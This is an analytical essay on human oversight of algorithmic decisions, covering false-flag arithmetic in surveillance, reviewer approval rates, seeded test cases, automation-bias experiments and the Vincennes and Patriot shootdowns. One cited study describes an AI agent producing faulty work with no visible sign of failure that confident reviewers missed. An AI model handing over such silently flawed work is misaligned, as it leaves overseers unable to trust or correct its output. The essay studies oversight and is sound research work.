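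Agencies often collect more data about more people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 4,400, and a city of one million innocent people would produce about 226 false flags.

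These errors are spread very unevenly. Suppose the authorities watch one neighbourhood more closely, so that its residents have a 1 percent chance of matching each attribute instead of 0.5 percent. By Pollanen's formula, an innocent resident's chance of being flagged rises several hundredfold, from 0.02 percent to about 8 percent. Pollanen argues that adjusting the threshold cannot remove this kind of disparity, though he accepts that a higher threshold for the neighbourhood could equalise the false flags. Officials would then have to judge identical records differently depending on where people live.

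Some searches of large populations do not fail in this way. Pollanen puts the chance that a standard DNA profile matches an innocent person at one in a trillion or less, so searching a million profiles will almost never produce a false match. Payment records and phone data are far less distinctive.

### How long the review takes

At two minutes a case, the caseworker would need 363 hours to review 10,890 flags, or about nine working weeks. At twenty seconds a case, reportedly about how long Israeli officers spent on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, she would need 60.5 hours. A ten-minute phone call would clear the farm worker, but calling every flagged claimant would take her 1,815 hours, close to a year's work.

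At two minutes a case, 333 of the 363 hours are spent on people who did nothing wrong. Checking their cases is the purpose of the review, though managers may see those hours as waste. If the time is cut, the caseworker may catch fewer errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, lists insufficient time with the information, badly designed screens and poor training among the things that keep overseers from noticing a problem. In the invented example, she catches half the false flags however long she takes, which probably overstates how many she would catch in a twenty-second review.

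Better software will not necessarily reduce the work of human review. In network security, where an analyst has to examine each false alarm, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that false-alarm percentages fell about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew considerably more than tenfold.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing

The fact that reviewers reject some of the software's outputs does not show that they are doing their job, though an organisation may cite it as evidence. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 flags, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. One finds all 50 errors and approves the rest. The other rejects 50 flags at random. Both approve 95 percent of the flags, but the random rejections include on average only two or three of the errors. The second caseworker therefore approves about 47 wrong flags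 and clears about 47 people whom the software flagged correctly.

The approval rate depends on three unknown quantities. If *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, then:

approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

Even someone who knows *e* cannot work out both *b* and *c* from one number. A low approval rate is no better as evidence. In the example with one million people, the caseworker approves only 53 percent of the flags, which looks strict, but 86 percent of the people she leaves on the list are innocent.

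An approval rate can, however, show that a review was bad if outsiders know roughly how often the software errs, though it can't show that the reviewer rejected the right files. If 92 percent of the flags are wrong and the caseworker approves 99 percent of all flags, she has let nearly every error through.

Psychologists separate these two things with *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) from how ready they are to report an error (response bias). The careful caseworker and her colleague are equally ready to reject a file, but only the careful one has any sensitivity. Researchers have applied the theory to people working with automated alarms since at least 1985, when *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods) covered factories, cockpits and power plants. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer,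 Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to calculate how much a human contributes when an autonomous weapon proposes targets and an operator approves or aborts each attack. The operator's share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the software's proposal is known, divided by the uncertainty without that knowledge. It is 0 percent for an operator who always follows the software and 100 percent for one whose decisions are unrelated to its output. They find that if the software distinguishes targets from other objects more than twice as well as the operator can, her share falls below 20 percent, even though she makes the final decision on every attack. If the time available is ignored,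 her share is the same whether she has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it.

The invented caseworker fits this pattern fairly well. On Douer and Meyer's scale, the software discriminates about 2.8 times as well as she does, and by their formula her share is about 21 percent. The settings differ, since a fifth of the objects in their main example are targets, but the reviewer has a small part in the outcome in both calculations.

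But their measure has the same weakness as the approval rate. A caseworker who cleared the same number of flags at random would also score 21 percent, because the formula measures how far her decisions depart from the software's, not whether they are correct. Douer and Meyer avoid the problem by assuming a rational operator who knows exactly how good the software is, but an agency checking its own staff cannot assume that.

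Regulators ask reviewers to do more than sometimes depart from the software's output. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in 2019 that reviewers must not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation and must have the authority and competence to go against it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further and calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A record of how often reviewers approved or rejected recommendations cannot establish whether they had that impact.

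### Seeded test cases

The agency can measure *c* directly with seeded test cases, which are files whose correct answer it already knows. It might take 100 old claims that the software flagged and a thorough investigation later cleared, disguise the names, and add them to the caseworker's ordinary work over several months. If she clears 50 of them, her estimated catch rate is 50 percent. The agency also needs to seed cases of actual fraud, because a caseworker who overruled every flag would score perfectly on the cleared claims. No decision on a seeded file should take effect, especially if the reviewer is approving air strikes.

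Because 100 cases are only a sample, the estimate comes with a margin of error. For *n* seeds, the usual 95 percent margin is approximately:

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

With 100 seeds and a catch rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. It would be about 22 points with 20 seeds and about 5 with 400. So 100 seeds are enough to distinguish a caseworker who catches half the errors from one who rejects files at random, but not from one who catches 55 percent.

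Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years, to find out how many it takes to tell good officers from bad ones. If the images were difficult enough, about 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

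They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Officers who did better on the projected images were more likely to find the real items, so the scores were useful. But officers found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items. Some projected images look artificial, and officers may recognise those they have seen before. An agency should therefore treat a score on seeded files as probably too high, and replace the files regularly.

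Seeds may improve the review as well as measure it. People are worse at spotting things that seldom occur, and airports use projected threats partly so that screeners see threats more often. A caseworker reviewing flags that are 95 percent right faces the same difficulty, because only one in 20 is wrong.

Asking reviewers how confident they are, or checking that they opened the file, would take fewer resources than testing them with seeds but may not show whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these faults, and many had run checks too general to reveal them. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice for regulators between simple checklists that may not work and tests that take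 a lot of resources, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Reviewing 100 seeds at two minutes each takes less than three and a half hours, but most of the resources go into establishing the right answers.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every error alike, though some errors do more harm than others. The caseworker saves 4,995 honest people from losing their payments and lets 90 fraudsters go, which is worthwhile unless missing one fraudster does as much harm as 55 wrongful suspensions. What the agency does with the remaining list matters more. If it telephones all 5,805 people, a list that is 14 percent right may be acceptable. If an army bombed everyone on such a list, it would kill about six people wrongly for each intended target. Douer and Meyer also find that an operator who weighs errors very differently from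 the software's designers should follow the software less, even if it is better than she is at telling cases apart.

Douer and Meyer assume that the operator has information independent of the software's. This assumption fails when a caseworker reads the same faulty tax record as the software. Suppose half the false flags come from such records, and she catches none of those but half of the others. Then 7,492 honest people stay on the list instead of 4,995, and only about 10 percent of the remaining flags are right. A second caseworker with the same file would not catch the errors caused by faulty records, but a phone call to the claimant might.

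**Uncertain ground truth.** The example assumes that each person either is or is not a fraudster and that someone can find out which. In practice, seeded test cases come from earlier decisions, which may be wrong. If past investigators treated late wages as hidden income, a caseworker who correctly clears the farm worker will fail the test. The problem is worse in war, where lawyers can disagree about whether a man was taking a direct part in the fighting and the strike may have destroyed the evidence.

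**Adversaries.** People who know what the software looks for can change their behaviour. If fraudsters learn to report steady earnings and the software catches only 45 percent of them, it still flags 9,990 honest people, and the share of correct flags falls from 8.3 to 4.3 percent before review. An enemy can also use decoys to trigger mistaken flags. If the number of flags doubles but the staff stays the same, reviewers have half as long for each case. Seeds drawn from last year's files will not contain the new methods, so testers also have to write cases designed to deceive the software and the reviewer.

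## Experiments on human reviewers and surveys of opinion

The example calculation assumes that the caseworker catches half of the false flags. To learn what people actually do, researchers give volunteers a task, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* leads them to rely on it despite conflicting evidence. Psychologists divide this bias into errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to think it better than their own judgment.

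### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, usually gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

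Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. Because the advice was random and the question was yes-or-no, about half of the recommendations contradicted the participant's answer. If participants rarely switched after advice that agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. These estimates measure reliance rather than error, because someone who switched may have switched to the right answer.

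Many participants had good reason to take advice, because they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5. It is more worrying that they made so little use of information about the adviser. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn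 and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

Even those figures understate the influence of bad advice, because only someone whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the young public 52 percent. If both groups did about as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon roughly one correct answer in nine, and the public one in three.

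Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so for that figure to be true, participants would have had to reject nearly all of its correct advice. Cadets who were right three times out of four can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. The figure seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even if it already matched the AI's, so it is a poor measure of aversion.

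The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' better results may be due to West Point teaching its students about AI, though they accept that they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets were also American, while the public came from nine countries.

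Neither experiment could test for errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. An officer makes this kind of error by approving a strike on a school because the software did not mark it as one.

### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, without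 ever learning whether they had been right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than a projected one. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

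Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult, because two observers who are each right 72 percent of the time and make mistakes independently disagree in about 40 percent of cases. A participant in the laboratory should therefore have expected about five disagreements in 12 rounds even with a competent robot, and got about six. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, it made sense to change answers they were unsure of, and those who changed their answers had been less confident at the start. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without any evidence of its accuracy.

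An officer who never learns what earlier strikes hit may review hundreds of recommendations and still have no way to tell whether the system is any good.

### Drone operators and moral advice

Besides settling factual questions, such as an aircraft's identity, officers have to judge whether an attack is worth the harm to civilians. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, introduced a task for studying such decisions. In a later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one.

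The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, including the conservative one. But an indirect measure of whether they felt in control of their actions rose in the morally difficult cases. Such measures usually rely on how people perceive the time between an action and its effect. Evidently, people's sense of causing something doesn't always match their willingness to say they are responsible for it.

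Feeling less responsible does not reduce an operator's actual responsibility. The result still matters to anyone who relies on a human signature as a safeguard, because an officer who feels that the AI shares the decision may check it less carefully.

The advisers in the aircraft and missile tasks mainly gave a verdict, whereas a current language model can also argue for one. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave participants AI-generated or human advice with reasons. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to respect a moral rule made participants more likely to do so, while advice to maximise the number saved had little effect. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed what people chose. AI advice was about as influential as human advice, which counts against the idea that people defer more to machines than to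 other people. But a language model can advise thousands of officials at once, so a flaw in its reasoning can affect far more decisions than the same flaw in one persuasive colleague's reasoning.

### Hiring, lending and public services

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

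About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues had told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

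Most of the professionals gave little weight to either AI's advice. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Following its advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than biased in their favour. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the gender gap. A supervisor would not have noticed the discrimination by examining a single choice, because it appears only across many choices.

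EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In interviews, 13 of the participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A bank that wants its staff to resist discriminatory advice would have to make that part of their job.

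People may also follow advice selectively, when it confirms what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude this, but in their comparison the professionals' preferences mattered about as much without an AI as with one. Three experiments on decisions about schoolteachers tested the idea more directly. In the first, participants who saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source the prediction came from. This pattern did not appear in the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied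 on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed those that matched their professional intuition. Officers who do this can correct some of the software's errors if they and the software make different mistakes. But if a model has learned past investigators' suspicion of lone parents, a caseworker who shares that suspicion will find the model's flags convincing.

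### Whether adding a human improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains. Combining the two improved results when the human alone was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better.

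Suppose a fraud model is right on 90 percent of a set of files and a caseworker is right on 75 percent. If she overrules the model whenever she disagrees, the final decisions are all hers, and accuracy falls to 75 percent. She improves on the model only if she can tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right. People who don't know how accurate the model is, or how accurate they are themselves, cannot do this reliably.

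The average across these 106 experiments is a poor guide to any particular office, since a caseworker who can telephone a claimant has information that the software lacks. The average also reflects only accuracy. A benefit agency may want human review partly so that someone can hear an objection and give a reason, which the experiments were not designed to measure.

### Which remedies helped

Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on how far police officers trusted software's recommendations, although designers often hope that explanations will help people notice wrong advice. The professionals in the hiring experiment saw the grade for each characteristic, which could include a double plus for being male and a double minus for being female, and the generic AI still shifted their choices towards men. Because every AI group received these explanations, the experiment does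 not show whether people would have done even worse without them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the finding that poorly designed explanations can increase misplaced trust. The designs that worked best made people check the output independently.

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, or show it only when people ask for it. These techniques are called *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that they reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so people in a busy office might be tempted to switch them off.

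Asking reviewers to decide first is not enough, because many participants in both the aircraft and the missile experiments abandoned the answers they had recorded before receiving advice. An agency could also require a caseworker to write down the evidence for her first answer and, if she changes it, the new evidence that persuaded her. She would then have to find support for the change in the file, since the score alone would not count as a reason.

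Holding people accountable can reduce their errors, depending on what they are accountable for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that volunteers using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A caseworker whose managers count how many files she closes is accountable for speed, which gives her a reason to agree with the software.

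Some evidence supports training that includes failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, let some of 24 participants experience rare faults in a diagnostic aid while they were learning to use it. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. This fits a finding from Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has never seen a system fail has little reason to keep checking it. The West Point results are weaker evidence for training, because people were not randomly assigned to the academy.

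### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, an agency can still cite its human reviewer as a safeguard and so win approval for software that should have been rejected. When the software harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

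Green would move the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

One answer is that even poor review protects some people. The caseworker in the calculation clears 4,995 honest claimants and leaves another 4,995 on the list. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the review helps the people she clears. But if managers approved the software only because a human would check it, then without the review nobody would have been flagged, and the review has left the 4,995 still on the list worse off. We cannot learn which is true from experiments on reviewers, because it depends on how officials decide what to buy.

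A defender of human oversight can also object that most of the experiments test a bad form of it, in which people have a few seconds, no access to further evidence and no one to consult. This would not meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. An agency that gives its reviewers time, knowledge and real power might get much better results. Green can accept this, because he asks the agency to prove it first. Seeded test cases would be one way to do so.

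A committee that examines a fraud model in advance cannot foresee every claimant's circumstances. Green's proposal for institutional review would therefore work better as a condition on human review than as a replacement for it.

The same argument applies to a targeting system. If an army justifies the system on the grounds that an officer approves each strike, it should have to show that officers under realistic pressure can recognise the system's errors.

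### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Opinion polls have some bearing on the legal debate because the law of war refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". Opponents of autonomous weapons cite polls as evidence that the weapons offend it. In a 2021 Ipsos poll conducted in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 percent of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 21 percent supported it. The question described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but it included no comparison with another way of fighting.

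Horowitz (2016), in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, argued that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In survey experiments, he varied what Americans knew before they gave an opinion. They were more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

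This opposition can still be sincere. People who dislike a weapon may prefer it to losing soldiers, just as someone who opposes surveillance may accept it during a kidnapping. But a single percentage is weak evidence of a settled moral conviction, and the extra information given to respondents can be one-sided. Respondents who are told only that a weapon will save their own soldiers are likely to answer differently from those who are also told what happens if it mistakes a drilling truck for a launcher.

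Views of AI in general are also mixed. In the nine-country survey, 46 percent agreed that AI was more accurate than humans, 43 percent thought it dangerous and 36 percent found it sinister. Some respondents must have agreed with more than one of these statements. The statements are compatible, since a person can believe that a machine usually identifies aircraft well and still fear what a government will do with it.

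### What future officers say about trusting AI

The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than young members of the public but more cautious about its accuracy. Among the young public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. Kahn and colleagues cite similar results from surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who wrote *Killer Robots*. In those surveys, military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armed forces should use and supervise it.

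In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decision-making in the military, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as minimizing deaths.

Such statements are hard to weigh, because someone persuaded by advice may sincerely believe they worked out the answer themselves. In the West Point experiment, neither participants' general attitude to AI nor their knowledge of it reliably predicted whether they followed its wrong advice. An army should therefore not treat a sceptical answer on a questionnaire as proof that an officer will catch errors.

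### Whom people blame

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. A human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch. Most respondents who were willing to judge the machines thought that all three should launch the missile. But their blame varied with who decided and whether the missile was launched. The researchers think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command whose orders can justify the pilot's actions, and are less inclined to see a machine that way.

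*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* points out that other findings on blame conflict. Danaher cited experiments in which people blamed a robot more if it looked human. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 volunteers guided several aircraft past enemy fire with recommendations from a virtual teammate. They blamed the teammate less if it was human-like and junior in rank. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a designer can shift blame by changing how a machine presents itself, without changing how well it works.

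Blame surveys can't settle whether there is a responsibility gap. The drone does not become a fit subject for punishment because most people blame it for the child's death, and the pilot may have a valid excuse even if most people blame him. But the surveys can help predict who will face public anger after a mistake, which matters for Danaher's worry about scapegoats.

### What volunteers can show about trained staff

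Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of ordinary adults by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Later results from West Point cast doubt on this, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young members of the public. An error rate from an online survey is therefore a poor estimate of how often officers would make mistakes. Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for officers, because they have not yet worked under fire or for a commander who wants more targets.

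Training may also change how people feel about disobeying. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared officer cadets with civilians and found that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. If a commander has endorsed a targeting system, a junior officer may feel that rejecting its recommendation is like rejecting an order, whereas a civilian who disagrees with a robot on a screen is not in a comparable position.

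Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task did not resemble real military procedures. An actual strike may involve several analysts, a lawyer and video of the target, any of which could expose an error that a lone volunteer would miss. But people who rely on the same software output may only appear to be independent checks.

Error rates also differ between the experiments and real use. Advice in the aircraft and missile experiments was wrong about half the time. A system that an army or agency has tested properly may be wrong much less often, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that its users would then become less alert. In a search for rare fraud, by contrast, most flags are wrong, and a reviewer who saw the results of her cases would soon learn to doubt the flags.

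Experiments are better at testing what causes a change than at estimating how common it is. Because Holbrook and colleagues made the robot disagree at random, they could be confident that its disagreement caused people to change their answers. The hiring experiment is good evidence that discriminatory advice can change the choices of working professionals. To find out how often such advice changes decisions in a particular bank, someone would have to test that bank's own staff on realistic files. The test would also have to include more than 12 choices, because a reviewer who is careful with the first dozen may be much less careful after a thousand.

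## Weapon accidents and who was held responsible

Naval and missile crews have had to sort friendly aircraft from enemy ones, as the volunteers did, but with real people on board. When crews misidentified aircraft, official investigators tried to reconstruct what the equipment displayed, what the crew believed and how long they had to decide. We can then check who, if anyone, was held responsible for the deaths.

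### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar and computers to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, rather than Aegis, selected the airliner as a target after his crew told him it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

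Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team found that the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony differed on almost every important point (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Only a code of a type that any aircraft can send | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
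| Altitude | Climbing, and above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending, and at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor, about 3 nautical miles from its centre line | Turning off the route into an attack position |

The design of the equipment contributed to the false identification. An aircraft's transponder replies with a code when a ship interrogates it. A sailor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil airlines and the Iranian military. He had to move his equipment's range setting by hand, and for almost 90 seconds he left it on the area around the airport, so the equipment kept receiving signals from there. The code he attributed to the airliner may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on a large display.

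One officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to shoot at 20 nautical miles but held his fire because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, where a glance would have shown the altitude rising. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

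Rogers had known about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He was also directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and a jammed gun forced the ship into a sharp turn that threw books and loose equipment off desks. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought Rogers had less than a minute for the final decision. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, but the pilot was probably too busy with his climb and with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

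Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Because people introduced the errors, the case is evidence against assuming that a human in the loop will make a system safer. But equipment that works as designed can still be badly designed for a crew under fire. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing altitude on the large displays and making the transponder equipment follow the selected aircraft. All the information Rogers needed was available in one room, but nobody brought it together, a step Article 36 would require for meaningful control.

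### No discipline for the crew

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner take off towards a gunfight. The investigation records that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during that fight. According to a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Crist reported one administrative censure, and the Defense Secretary told him to withdraw it. That left no officer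 or sailor facing discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Rogers kept his command and later received a medal for his service as captain.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed two aircraft from their own side.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, local time, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and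 they followed their rules of engagement.

The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the lack of a transponder signal. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of just those that Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the Patriot crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

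The Vincennes crew misread correct data. In the Patriot case, the software's classification was wrong and the crew trusted it. A human approved that attack too, but the classification largely determined the decision because the crew had almost nothing to check it against.

On 2 April, a Patriot destroyed an American F/A-18 fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions the death of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers ordered the launchers to be made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

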